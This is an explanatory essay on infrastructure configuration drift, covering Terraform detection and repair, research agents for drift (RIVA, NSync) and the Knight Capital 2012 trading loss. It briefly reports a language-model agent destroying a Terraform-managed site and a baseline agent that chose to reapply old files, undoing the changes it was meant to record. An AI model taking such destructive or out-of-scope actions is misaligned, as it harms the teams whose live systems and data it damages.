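# Configuration drift: how small approved changes to infrastructure add up, and what that predicts for AI operations agents

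## What configuration drift is and how small changes add up

Configuration drift happens when a computer system's settings gradually diverge from what its owners intend. These settings determine how servers, networks and cloud services behave, such as which programs and versions run, which machines may connect to each other, who may log in and what they may change. People, scripts and other automated programs alter these settings all day, mostly in small steps and for good reasons. Operations agents, which are language-model systems that can inspect and change running infrastructure through tools, have recently begun to do the same.

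The desired state is the configuration the owners have declared, usually in files. The actual state is the configuration of the running system. Suppose a file allows connections to a customer database only from the company's own network, and an engineer opens the database to a supplier who is helping with a repair. If the engineer forgets to close it again, the two states differ, and they differ a little more with every such episode. Reconciliation means bringing them back into agreement, either by closing the database to the supplier or by editing the file to permit the supplier's access.

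*Configuration Drift* (Morris, 2012) describes how running servers grow more and more different through ad hoc manual changes, updates and "general entropy". Kief Morris wasn't sure whether he had coined the term or picked it up, most likely from Puppet Labs, the maker of a configuration tool. *Why Order Matters* (Traugott and Brown, 2002) had already described live machines "drifting away" from their baseline.

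Morris first used "configuration drift" to mean differences between servers. In his post *Snowflakes as Code* (2021, updated 2025), he noted that people now use it to mean a mismatch between the code that describes an environment and the infrastructure deployed there. *RIVA* (2026), which proposes language-model agents for detecting drift, uses the newer sense.

A third kind of decay doesn't quite fit either sense. Even when owners copy every change into the files, so that desired and actual state agree line for line, the desired state can still get worse. Each line had a reason when someone wrote it, but nobody has read the files as a whole since. The harm is similar, so it makes sense to count this as drift too, although a tool that compares the two states will find nothing wrong.

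### Files, controllers and approvals

Infrastructure as code (IaC) is the practice of describing infrastructure in text files, keeping every version of those files, and letting a tool create and change the real resources to match. To add a server, an engineer edits a file, a colleague reads the edit, and the tool creates the server. Terraform, the best-known such tool for cloud services, works out the necessary steps by comparing the files with its own record of what exists. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, calls such tools the standard way to manage cloud resources but describes drift as a persistent problem. Anyone with the right permissions can still change a setting in the cloud provider's web console, and a change that bypasses the files in this way is called an out-of-band change.

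A controller is a program that repeatedly compares a system's actual state with its desired state and acts to bring the two closer. A common example, also used in Kubernetes' *Controllers*, is a thermostat, which measures the room's temperature and switches the heating on or off to match the owner's setting. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, contains many controllers, each with a narrow job. One makes sure a given task runs to completion, and another can add machines when the existing ones are full. Because they all work on the same system at the same time, a cluster (the group of machines under Kubernetes' control) may never reach a stable state. According to the documentation, this is acceptable as long as the controllers keep running and can make useful changes.

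Many organisations approve changes using ITIL, a body of guidance on running IT services, which distinguishes three types of change. For a normal change, someone assesses the risk and a designated authority approves or rejects it, sometimes on the advice of a board. An emergency change goes through a faster route because something is already broken. A standard change is one of a type that the organisation has approved in advance as low-risk, so individual instances need no further approval. ServiceNow's *Change types*, the manual for a change-tracking product, requires standard changes to have a "proven history of success" and exempts them from peer and board approval. Atlassian's *ITSM for high-velocity teams* gives as examples adding storage, swapping a failing router for an identical one and creating a new database instance. Boards are also less central than their reputation suggests,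 since the current edition of ITIL, according to Metro State's *Change Enablement*, encourages organisations to hand authorisation to peer reviewers or automated tests. How effective these approvals are at preventing problems is a disputed empirical question.

### Four ways of accumulating

In computing, changes that leave no record are usually made during an outage. Chad Fowler (2013), in *Trash Your Servers and Burn Your Code*, describes a team that fixes the problem with a quick edit, promises to put it into the configuration tool later, and goes to bed exhausted. Scheduled jobs that only one person knows about also turn up, and after some years the server is a "house of cards" that everybody is afraid to touch.

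Convenience also causes drift. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) points out that an engineer looking for the best value of a scaling factor would have to write and deploy code for each trial, whereas a trial in the dashboard takes one click. The people who maintain the files then cannot immediately tell when the value changed, or why. Drift can also occur without human involvement. *RIVA* lists automated scaling among the causes, along with cloud interfaces that create a resource with wrong or missing attributes and report no error.

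Unrecorded differences between servers also create more differences. A script written for identical servers will fail on some that differ, and Morris says in *models for server updates* that this unreliability leads to an "Automation Fear Spiral". Engineers who distrust the tool have one more reason to make the next change by hand.

Other changes are recorded but never removed. An office might lend a key to each contractor and note every loan in a book, but never ask for a key back. Temporary permissions and half-finished experiments can stay in infrastructure the same way. *Snowflakes as Code* mentions people who start an idea in a test environment and leave it there when other priorities come up, and others who write a value separately into each environment's code because they don't have time to make it a parameter. These changes are all in the files under somebody's name, so a search for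 out-of-band changes won't find them.

Some changes do harm only in combination, just as a blood thinner and an anti-inflammatory drug prescribed by different doctors can cause bleeding in a patient who takes both. One of these changes may leave a latent misconfiguration, a wrong setting that has no effect until another change or event activates it, but the setting may have met every standard that applied when someone approved it. Traugott and Brown cite a study of Red Hat Linux packages in which installation order could matter even when the packages declared no dependency on one another. In their own example, an administrator strips the comments out of a configuration file. This doesn't affect how the machine runs, but two years later a colleague misjudges a new change because the explanation is gone.

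Finally, people check less carefully after repeated success, as when a driver who has never seen anything in the blind spot begins to skip the check. The standard change builds this into procedure, which is reasonable for routine work such as adding a disk. But the past successes happened on earlier versions of the system. Even if creating a database was harmless forty times, the forty-first joins a system with forty more databases and whatever else has changed in the meantime. The earlier changes may also have caused harm that nobody has noticed yet.

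### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers show how differently these processes grow. If each change independently has a 1% chance of introducing a harmful fault, the chance of at least one fault in 100 changes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a reviewer catches 90% of the faults, the chance that a change introduces one falls to 0.1%, and the chance of at least one in 100 changes falls to about 10%.

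The same 100 changes form 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 / 2). Suppose one pair in 10,000 interacts harmfully even though both changes are fine alone. The chance of at least one harmful pair is then 1 − 0.9999⁴⁹⁵⁰, or about 39%. Reviewing changes one at a time doesn't lower this chance, because the reviewer finds nothing wrong with either change in the pair.

| Changes in force | At least one single fault, no review | At least one single fault, with review | Pairs | At least one bad pair |
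|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 45 | 0.4% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% | 1,225 | 12% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 4,950 | 39% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% | 19,900 | 86% |

Expected numbers show the pattern more clearly than probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. With *n* changes, a fault rate *p* and a rate *q* of bad pairs, we expect *np* single faults and *qn*(*n* − 1)/2 bad pairs. The number of bad pairs grows roughly with the square of *n*, so going from 100 changes to 200 doubles the single faults but roughly quadruples the bad pairs. On the figures above, bad pairs overtake the single faults that slip past review after 21 changes, compared with 201 if there were no review. Better review of single changes therefore means that interactions make up most of the remaining problems after fewer changes.

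The calculation assumes independent faults, constant rates and no removals, and none of these assumptions holds in real infrastructure. Most pairs of settings don't interact, while a few central components interact with nearly everything, so bad pairs will cluster. Clustering doesn't change the expected number of bad pairs, but it tends to lower the chance of having at least one. A reviewer who knows the system well will catch some interactions. Teams also remove changes, and having 50 in force instead of 100 reduces the chance of a bad pair from 39% to 12%. However, the calculation ignores interactions among three changes, which would raise the estimated risk, and 100 changes form 161,700 triples.

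The real rates are unknown, so the percentages are not useful as forecasts. The difference in growth does carry over to real systems, and practitioners report something like it. *Configuration Synchronization* (2013) observes that the work of managing each additional element of a server grows non-linearly because of the "potential interactions, integrations, and dependencies" among the elements. If that is right, the remedy for bad pairs has to be a whole-state check, which tests the complete configuration a change would produce instead of reviewing the change alone.

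### The early dispute over the remedy

Administrators were arguing about how to keep machines in order long before anyone spoke of IaC. Mark Burgess, a physicist in Oslo, introduced CFEngine in 1993. According to his slides in *Cfengine some facts*, he meant it to document desired state rather than "change algorithms". His paper *A Site Configuration Engine* illustrates the difference with the symbolic link, which makes one file name point to another. The ordinary command for creating a link gives an error if someone runs it twice. CFEngine first checks whether the link exists, creates it if it is missing, and does nothing if it is correct. An administrator can therefore put the rules for all machines into one central file and run it any number of times.

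Burgess called this convergence. Each run should bring a machine closer to the desired state, whatever condition it is in, and, according to *Evaluation of cfengine's immunity model of system maintenance*, never make it worse. In *Testable System Administration*, he compares the method to satellite navigation, which recomputes the route to the driver's destination when a road is closed. Even a small surprise, however, breaks a recipe that starts from a fixed initial state. If no change affects any other, the repairs can also be made in any order. Burgess concedes that no actual system meets this condition, since software packages link settings in ways nobody foresees, but he thinks the approximation has worked remarkably well. Puppet, a later tool, adopted part of his approach.

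Steve Traugott drew nearly the opposite lesson. In March 1994 he sketched a tool, later named ISconf, to manage 300 machines at a bank. It applied the same operations in the same order on every machine, at first more by accident than by design. Traugott and Brown later made this a principle, arguing that the cheapest way to keep two machines identical is to make the same changes on both in the same order. The tool keeps a journal of every change since installation, and an administrator can rebuild a lost machine by replaying the journal.

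Traugott and Brown object to convergence because a convergent tool manages only a chosen subset of files. The rest may differ from machine to machine, and nobody can tell whether those differences will interfere with a future change, because nobody knows what the future changes will be. They grant that convergence is far better than no system at all, and better than their own method at noticing and repairing deviations. The evidence on both sides is thin by later standards. Each side was defending a tool it had written, and Traugott and Brown base their claims about cost on their own experience and a calculated example.

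A third approach is to replace machines instead of repairing them. *Phoenix Server* (2012) recommends destroying servers at regular intervals and rebuilding them from scratch, because a tool that re-applies configuration can only correct the areas someone has told it to control. *Immutable Server* (2013) goes further: nobody changes a server after deployment, and every update means building a new image, testing it and replacing the old machines. Chad Fowler argued for the same practice in a post that month, and O'Reilly's *An introduction to immutable infrastructure* credits him with the term "immutable infrastructure." With this method, even a small change to a web server's settings may require a rebuild, and Burgess had already compared wiping a machine to tearing down a building to change a lightbulb. Data must also be stored somewhere that survives the server.

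In 2012, Morris recommended continuously re-applying the settings that matter most and frequently rebuilding everything else, which still seems sensible. Of the three approaches, rebuilding is the most thorough against unrecorded changes on a server, since it wipes out even those that nobody knew about. But it doesn't remove a permission that someone recorded properly and nobody needs any more, because the new machine comes up with the same permission in place.

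## A Terraform-managed cloud account: how drift arises, is detected and is repaired

Rebuilding a server erases any changes made on it, but much of a cloud account lies outside its servers, including firewall rules, access keys, storage settings and the list of servers itself. How Terraform tracks these determines which kinds of drift it can detect.

Suppose a company runs a web shop on Amazon Web Services (AWS). Its Terraform files describe one server and one security group, AWS's name for a set of firewall rules attached to a server. The group admits only customers' web traffic. One night the shop stops responding. The engineer on call uses the AWS web console to open port 8080 to any address on the internet, so that a colleague can reach a diagnostic page from home. The engineer also creates an extra server to take some of the load. The shop recovers, but nobody adds either change to the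 Terraform files.

### Files, state file and cloud

Three things now describe this account. The configuration files hold the desired state. The state file is Terraform's record of the resources it manages. It stores the cloud's identifier for each resource and the attributes the resource had when Terraform last saved the record, and it connects a name in the files, such as "web server", to one machine. The cloud holds the actual state, but not in one place. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* explains that each kind of resource has its own interface, and that reading a server's settings requires already knowing that the server exists.

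Terraform's working cycle has three steps, which HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the manual page from the company that makes Terraform, sets out:

- Refresh reads the current attributes of every resource in the state file and updates the record.
- Plan compares the configuration files with the updated record and lists the actions that would make the cloud match the files.
- Apply carries out those actions and saves the new state file.

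Plan and apply both begin with a refresh, but they hold the result in memory and, according to HashiCorp's *Run a refresh-only operation*, don't write it to the state file until an apply finishes. A plan can go out of date if somebody changes the cloud before the apply. Two options also make a plan incomplete. One skips the refresh to save time, so the plan ignores changes made outside Terraform. The other limits the plan to chosen resources and their dependencies, and HashiCorp advises against using it routinely because drift elsewhere goes undetected.

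### What the next plan reports

The next morning a colleague edits an unrelated setting and runs a plan. The plan's output for port 8080 depends on how the engineer opened the port.

In HashiCorp's tutorial *Manage resource drift*, the user creates a new security group that opens port 8080 and puts it on the server in place of the original group. The server is in the state file and its list of groups has changed, so a normal plan proposes to restore the original list. If a colleague applies that plan to make an unrelated edit, port 8080 closes too. The new group isn't in the state file, so it stays in the account, attached to no server.

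An engineer in a hurry would more likely add a rule to the existing group, and then the plan may report nothing. Khan described this on HashiCorp's forum in *Discrepancy in terraform remote state file (S3)*. Khan had a group with five rules and a server with seven tags, all created by Terraform. An extra tag showed up in the normal plan. An extra rule didn't, but it did appear in a refresh-only plan, which lists every difference between the state file and the managed resources in the cloud. Another forum member replied that this depends on the provider, the plug-in that connects Terraform to a particular cloud. Tags probably have to match the files exactly. A group's rules can come from several places, so the plug-in doesn't mark an extra one for removal.

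That reply was partly from memory, but *Newsflash* (driftctl, 2021), the transcript of a talk by the makers of the free drift-detection tool driftctl, gives a matching account. It describes a team whose firewall had gained a rule admitting anyone from anywhere. The team expected Terraform to report the new rule, as it would have reported an edit to an existing one, but it didn't, and the rule stayed live for weeks or months.

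The extra server appears in neither kind of plan. During a refresh, Terraform requests settings only for the resources in its state file, and the server isn't in it. The server can run for years without software updates while every plan shows no changes to make.

| Change in the console | Refresh-only plan lists it | Normal plan lists it | Effect of the next apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an existing firewall rule | Yes | Yes | Restores the rule in the files |
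| Putting a new security group on the server | Yes, as a change to the server | Yes, as a change to the server | Restores the original group and leaves the new one in the account |
| Adding a rule to the existing group | Yes | Not always | Often none |
| Creating an extra server | No | No | None |

### Why engineers go around the files

*Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, a paper written mostly by AWS employees, describes three typical situations drawn from interviews at a major cloud provider. During an incident, engineers use whatever is fastest, including ready-made repair scripts that call the cloud directly. When tuning performance, they try out values by hand to save time. When debugging a live system, they turn on extra logging, tracing or a temporary dashboard, for which IaC tools offer little support. The paper treats all of these as valid changes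 and attributes the drift to not copying the results back into the files. It doesn't report how often each situation occurs, so it doesn't show which is the most common. A temporary dashboard perhaps shouldn't go into the files at all, since it should be deleted after debugging.

The makers of driftctl did a larger survey, though they had a product to promote. Their co-founder Stephane Jourdan reports interviews with more than 50 teams and survey responses from 150. In a preview of the results, The Chief I/O's *Why you should take care of infrastructure drift*, the driftctl team names two of the most common causes: console changes that nobody transfers to the code, and changes that reach some environments but not others. The team also found that drift often comes from applications and scripts that call the cloud's API on their own. One interviewee was locked out of Microsoft's cloud after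 a default authentication setting changed from true to false. Neither account gives a percentage for any cause, so the survey is useful mainly as a list of causes. Its findings on manual changes agree with the interviews described earlier, but they also indicate that locking people out of the console wouldn't be enough to prevent drift.

### Three ways of finding drift

The simplest method is to run a plan on a timer, as many of the driftctl team's interviewees did. With the `-detailed-exitcode` option, Terraform ends a plan with code 0 if there is nothing to change, 2 if there are changes and 1 if the plan failed, so a short script can raise an alert. A script that alerts only on code 2 would treat a failed plan as free of drift, and failures are common. When Bhagvanthakur tested a drift scanner built on Terraform, 80% of the workspaces (sets of Terraform files, each with its own state file)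 failed at first because files with variable values were missing. Finding those files automatically cut the failure rate to 15%. As the table above shows, a scheduled plan can also miss the open port and will always miss the extra server.

An inventory scan lists what the cloud account contains and looks for each item in the state files. driftctl works this way, according to Help Net Security's *Infrastructure drift*. In the talk's demonstration, it found the new firewall rules that Terraform hadn't reported, and when the presenter created a storage bucket in the console, the next scan listed that too. A scan would therefore find the shop's extra server. *Mitigating configuration drift in infrastructure-as-code systems* (Pohjola, 2025) combines the two methods in a tool for Google's cloud. The tool runs Terraform's plan, searches separately for resources missing from the files, and generates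 the commands to import them.

Scanning everything takes many requests, across every region and type of resource, and providers limit how many a customer may send. *Infrastructure drift and drift detection explained* (Place, 2022) suggests checking access rights every hour and less critical services once a day. Scans miss any server that someone creates and deletes between them. A scan also doesn't show why a resource exists, which matters because deleting the wrong one may cause an outage.

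The third source of evidence is the audit log. The console, the command line and Terraform all make changes through calls to the cloud provider's interface, and AWS records these calls in a service called CloudTrail. The engineer's changes would appear there as a call that adds a firewall rule and a call that starts a server, with the time and the account that made them. Most logged events change nothing, which makes the relevant ones hard to find. In the test scenarios for NSync, the repair system that the reconciliation paper proposes, the smallest project produced 183 log events on average, of which fewer than 10 changed anything. The largest produced more than 3,700, of which about 8 did. Events can also arrive out of order, and a log that began last month won't include the creation of a server last year.

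A scan is better for finding the extra server and the log is better for working out why it is there, so a team that can use both probably should. Many teams have neither. In Firefly's *The State of IaC 2026* (2026), a survey by a company that sells drift detection, nearly 20% of respondents had no process for detecting or repairing drift.

### Ranking drift by severity

Detection creates its own problem, which is long lists of differences that nobody reads. HashiCorp's *How Drift Detection Helps Maintain a Secure Infrastructure*, written by its head of security, complains that home-made drift reports give no context for telling necessary changes from unwanted ones. Bhagvanthakur's tool, tfdrift, tries to help by sorting each difference into one of four levels:

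- Critical covers firewall rules, access policies, encryption key policies and public access.
- High covers server sizes, database versions and storage encryption.
- Medium is the default for anything that no rule matches.
- Low covers tags, labels and descriptions.

The tool assigns the levels using a list of more than 60 patterns. Teams can edit the patterns or set the tool to skip drift they expect, such as changes in the number of servers in an automatically scaled group.

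Bhagvanthakur introduced 62 changes into an AWS test environment with 847 resources. Eight were security changes, 11 operational, 9 metadata and 34 automatic scaling. Showing only High and Critical alerts reduced the count from 62 to 17 (73%), and skipping expected drift reduced it to 12. Seven of the eight security changes remained visible. The paper reports this as 94%, but the correct figure is 87.5%, and one more miss would have lowered it to 75%. The missed change replaced the software version that a cloud function runs on, and it was rated Medium because no pattern covered it.

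The 73% saving also depends on the mix of changes. More than half were automatic scaling, which is easy to filter out, so a company with less of it would save less. Two engineers labelled the changes independently and agreed with the tool on 88% to 96% of them, depending on the level, which gives some support to the categories but not to the size of the saving. The patterns check which attribute changed but ignore its new value, so opening port 8080 to one home address and opening it to the whole internet both count as Critical. Because tfdrift gets its list of changes from Terraform, it can't rank the extra server.

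### Detection when the tools give wrong answers

A language-model agent could in principle do what a fixed list of patterns can't, by reading logs, querying the cloud and comparing the results with the Terraform files. But it depends on its tools. If a query for the shop's firewall rules fails silently and returns an empty list, the agent may conclude that port 8080 is closed.

As a safeguard, *RIVA* proposes checking every property in at least two different ways. One agent, the verifier, decides which property to check. Another writes and runs the commands, and must use a different tool from last time when it checks the same property again. They share a history of calls and results, and the verifier may draw a conclusion only when the history holds a required number of separate checks. For the shop, the agents could query AWS for the rules and also try to connect to port 8080 from outside.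 This assumes that two different tools are unlikely to fail in the same way, which is reasonable unless both use the same expired password.

The test used AIOpsLab, a benchmark from Microsoft Research that runs a small cloud application, injects faults and asks an agent to detect, locate or diagnose them. The research team sabotaged one tool at a time so that it returned an empty string in place of logs or metrics. Both RIVA and a standard single agent ran on the same open model, gpt-oss-120b, five times per task. These are the average success rates:

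| System | All tools working | Logs come back empty | Metrics come back empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one check per property | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, two checks | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three checks | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's main result is that RIVA raises accuracy with faulty tools from the single agent's 27.3% to 50.0%, averaging the last two columns. That is a real improvement, but the table is weak evidence that RIVA recovers from faulty tools. The single agent lost less than one percentage point on average when a tool broke, so there was little lost accuracy to recover. RIVA even did better with a broken tool than with working ones, which its design gives no reason to expect. One possible reason is that logs are long and confusing. On detection tasks, the single agent's success rate rose from 50.0% to 62.5% when the logs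 came back empty, and the paper suggests that it turned to the shorter metrics sooner and made up less.

*RIVA* credits most of the gain with working tools to dividing the labour between two agents. That explanation is doubtful too, because the version with one check per property also has two agents and does no better than a single agent. The compulsory second check seems to matter more. Requiring three checks brought the success rate to zero, because the benchmark didn't offer three different routes to the same fact and the agents searched until they ran out of steps.

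AIOpsLab tests whether an agent can find a fault in a running application, not whether it can detect drift, and the paper calls for a benchmark closer to real IaC deployments. The wrong answer used in the experiment, an empty string, is also fairly easy to distrust. *RIVA* describes a harder case, in which addresses have changed and a connectivity test passes because it reaches the wrong machine, but the experiment didn't include it. Even at its best, RIVA got only about half of the tasks right, too few for a team to rely on it without another detector.

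### Five repairs and how each goes wrong

Once the team has found the port and the server, it has to decide what to do with them. If nobody needs the port any more, the team can run `apply` to revert the change. But reverting causes problems when the system still depends on the change. If the engineer had also moved the shop to a larger machine, reverting would move it back to the smaller one and might cause the outage again. A colleague can also revert the drift by accident by applying an unrelated edit without reading the whole plan.

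The team can also **write the change into the code**. For the port, this means adding a rule to the configuration files. The server takes more work. Somebody writes a block that describes it, runs an import to tie the block to the existing server's identifier in the state file, then adjusts the block until a plan shows no changes. The risk is that a temporary measure becomes permanent. HashiCorp's tutorial ends with a port open to the entire internet in the declared configuration, which is harmless in an exercise. A team can also leave the repair incomplete by applying a refresh-only plan, which updates the state file but not the configuration files. The team may think it has accepted the change, but the next normal apply will try to undo it.

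A team can tell Terraform to ignore settings that another program legitimately changes, such as tags or the size of a scaling group. A line in the files names the attribute, and later plans leave it out. But the exception covers every future value. If the team ignores the server's list of security groups to keep port 8080 open, no normal plan will propose a correction when somebody later attaches a group that opens every port.

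The fourth option is to **reconcile continuously**, a practice known as GitOps. The team keeps the desired state in Git, which stores every version of a set of files, and a controller repeatedly makes the running system match it. Firefly's *Chaos under control* names Argo CD and Flux as tools that do this for Kubernetes clusters and quickly revert unauthorised changes. However, they cannot distinguish an emergency fix from an unauthorised change. A controller would close the port while the colleague was still reading the diagnostic page. To keep it open, the engineer would have to commit the change to Git or suspend the controller during the outage. The Chief I/O reports that teams find GitOps hard to follow at such times. The controller also applies any mistake in Git automatically, and several controllers can work against each other, as they did at Amazon DynamoDB in 2025.

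Finally, the team can **replace the resource**. Terraform has an option that destroys a chosen server and creates a new one from the same files, which is useful when nobody is sure what has changed inside the old one. Any data stored only on the old server's disk is lost, and the shop may be offline until the new server is ready, unless the files specify that it be created first. Somebody can also destroy far more than they meant to, because a single Terraform command can remove everything listed in its state file. A language-model agent has already destroyed a Terraform-managed site.

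None of these is right for every change. The shop should probably revert the port by hand, since the next apply might not do it, and then import the extra server if the load is still high or delete it if the load has gone down. The decision depends on why the engineer made each change, and neither the files nor the cloud contains that information.

### NSync: writing the changes back automatically

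Writing changes into the code takes the most work of these repairs, so the reconciliation paper uses a language-model agent, NSync, to do it. NSync reads the audit log and the Terraform files and produces a patch, a proposed edit to the files.

It first discards log events that only read information and merges repeated attempts. A language model then labels each remaining call as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something. This requires some understanding of the cloud because the calls' names are misleading. For example, the call that "authorizes" incoming traffic updates an existing security group, and the call that "runs" instances creates new servers. Fixed rules then reduce the labels to the changes that lasted. If someone attached a disk and detached it again, the two calls cancel out, and if someone created a server and adjusted it five times, only the creation remains.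 For the shop, the result would be one update to a security group and one new server.

The agent next edits the files in a loop. It can't test a patch by applying it, because that would change the live system, so it relies on two read-only tools. One lists the resources that still differ and shows where they are in the code. The other makes the agent check whether each of its edits was necessary. After a successful run, the agent may record what it learned in a text file for that project, such as that a certain setting has a different name in Terraform than in AWS.

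To evaluate this, the research team needed drift whose correct repair was already known. They took five public Terraform projects of 47 to 1,930 resources and a list of routine operations, mostly from AWS's own repair scripts. A language model turned each operation into a modified copy of the project's files. The team deployed the copy from a separate workspace, so that the original workspace had no record of the change, and kept the modified files as the answer key. This produced 372 scenarios. A patch counted as correct only if Terraform compared it with the answer key and the live cloud and found no remaining changes except importing the new resources.

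The baseline agent used the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the same log, along with ordinary file and command-line tools. Tokens in the table are the units of text that the model processes.

| System | Correct on one try | Correct on at least one of three tries | Tokens per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 49% | 71% | 0.69 million |
| NSync without project notes | 76% | 95% | 0.40 million |
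| NSync | 80% | 97% | 0.47 million |

The baseline agent relied on Terraform's normal plan, which treats the files as correct and proposes changes to the cloud to match them. Faced with a lot of this output, the agent sometimes decided to fix the drift by applying the old files, which would have undone the changes it was supposed to record. NSync's report of remaining differences avoids this mistake. On one of the projects, removing that report lowered success on three tries from 98% to 60%, and removing the self-review lowered it to 81%. The project notes helped less, and on one project they reduced success on a single try from 70% to 65%.

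These are strong results for a model from early 2025, and a newer one might well do better. But the test is easier than a real account in some respects. Every change came from a valid Terraform file, so it could be written cleanly in Terraform, which isn't true of everything people do in a console. Each scenario also contained one operation on an otherwise tidy project, whereas the shop may have had years of unrecorded changes.

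### Merging the patches unread

The 80% figure is the relevant one for a team that lets NSync's patches go straight into the files. The 97% figure counts a scenario as solved if any of three attempts was right, and the experiment identified the right one with an answer key, which a real team wouldn't have. If one patch in five is wrong and errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad patch among five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

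The harm depends on the error. According to the paper, the few scenarios that NSync still failed typically went wrong at the import. In one, the agent put a name and an identifier in the wrong order, so Terraform couldn't find the resource. That kind of error is a nuisance but easy to notice. If a patch described the shop's extra server but left out the import, Terraform would create a second server and leave the original unmanaged. If the patch gave a wrong attribute, the next apply would change the live server, and for some attributes Terraform would have to destroy the server and build a new one.

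A person who reads the plan before applying it would catch most of these errors, because a good patch should lead only to imports. But if the patch left out the extra server entirely, the plan would show nothing wrong, because the server isn't in the state file or the configuration files. The team would then think it had finished.

Correct patches may be the bigger problem, because NSync treats every change it detects as one to keep. The paper leaves separating wanted from unwanted changes to future work. NSync would write the extra server into the files even if an intruder had created it. It would also write in the opening of port 8080, which the engineer meant to last one night. After the merge, the files would match the cloud, with the port open to everyone, so neither a scheduled plan nor an inventory scan would report it as drift.

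## Knight Capital, 2003 to 2012: one server of eight left on old code

Knight Capital, a New Jersey stockbroking firm that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, provides a well-known example of drift in the older sense, between servers meant to be identical. On 1 August 2012, Knight lost more than $460 million after installing new software on only seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges.

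The fullest official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, published it as part of a settlement with the firm.

### Four changes over nine years

The eight servers ran a program called SMARS, which split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those out. Suppose a customer wants to buy 500 shares. SMARS might send child orders for 100 shares at a time, and it has to stop once the exchanges have filled all 500. According to the SEC, Knight made four changes that affected this process:

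- In 2003, Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers, where an incoming order could still activate it. While Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares already traded and told it to stop when the parent order was full.
- In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code so that another application could use it. This disabled the counter for Power Peg. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the move.
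- In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for the Retail Liquidity Program, a New York Stock Exchange scheme to give small investors better prices, which was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag (a yes/no setting sent with an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight intended to delete Power Peg in the same update, so that "yes" would mean only the new program.
- From 27 July, Knight installed the update on a few servers a day, and a technician missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required it.

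### Why the eighth server kept sending orders

Before the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, Knight received custome​rs' orders with the flag set to "yes" and meant to send them out for the opening. The seven updated servers handled these orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg.

Suppose the order for 500 shares went to that server. Power Peg sent child orders for 100 shares each, and an exchange filled them. After five, the customer had all 500 shares. Another part of Knight's system registered that the order was full, but that information never reached SMARS, and the counter no longer worked for Power Peg. Power Peg therefore kept sending child orders, and Knight itself ended up owning the extra shares.

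In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 parent orders into millions of child orders, which resulted in over 4 million trades, or roughly 19,000 per parent order. Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up with net purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 of those stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up over half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

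Knight first estimated the loss at about $440 million before tax, in a filing quoted by Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012). Knight Capital Group (2012) raised the figure to $461.1 million in its October results. Knight also paid a $12 million SEC penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

### Ninety-seven e-mails and a rollback

The first signs came at 8:01, when some customers' orders for pre-market trading caused an internal system to send automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of them to a group of Knight staff before the market opened at 9:30. The SEC found that Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and that staff generally didn't read them as they came in. Nobody used them to diagnose the fault later that morning.

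The wording can't have helped, because "disabled" would have sounded right to anyone who remembered that Knight had retired Power Peg. The message would have meant much more to someone who knew that the update was supposed to delete Power Peg.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order. Knight had given this account a limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped trading when the account exceeded it. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, so the person watching had to know it already. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

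The engineers then tried a normal repair, removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. This restored the old version, including Power Peg. Orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes", so these servers now did what the eighth had been doing. The old version had been safe in July only because no orders were switching on Power Peg, so the rollback could work only if Knight also stopped the flagged orders. The SEC doesn't say when the rollback happened or how much of the loss followed it.

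Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the losses, but Knight had no written guidance on when to do so. That decision is harder than it looks in hindsight. Allspaw (2019) contrasts the criticism of Knight for continuing to trade with the reaction when the New York Stock Exchange deliberately halted trading over a technical fault in July 2015. A newspaper article called that halt unnecessary.

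### What a reviewer could have seen

In 2003, a reviewer would have seen Power Peg as a working function that nobody needed any more. Leaving it in place seemed safer than deleting it, which might have broken something else. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, a retelling whose author got parts of the story "second- or third-hand" from insiders, describes Power Peg's code as deeply entwined with the rest of the program, which would explain why it stayed. But people usually don't test a function that nobody uses, so changes to the code around it can break it without anyone noticing. A good reviewer might have asked for a deadline for deleting it.

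The risk in the 2005 change was easier for a reviewer to spot. Power Peg relied on the counter, so moving the counter was an obvious reason to retest Power Peg, and the SEC thinks a retest could have revealed the fault. According to the insiders, the tests for Power Peg failed during this work, and engineers deleted them because the function was no longer in use. If that is true, Knight had direct evidence of the problem and discarded it. The SEC's findings don't mention the failed tests.

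The reused flag is the most interesting case because the new code could be correct and still dangerous. Updated servers no longer had Power Peg, so the flag had only one meaning there. To see the danger, a reviewer would have had to ask what a server on the old version would do with a flagged order. The broken counter was probably hard to spot by reading the code, but the update deleted the code that the flag used to activate. A reviewer could therefore have seen that the flag had a different meaning on old servers, and that alone was a good reason to use a new one.

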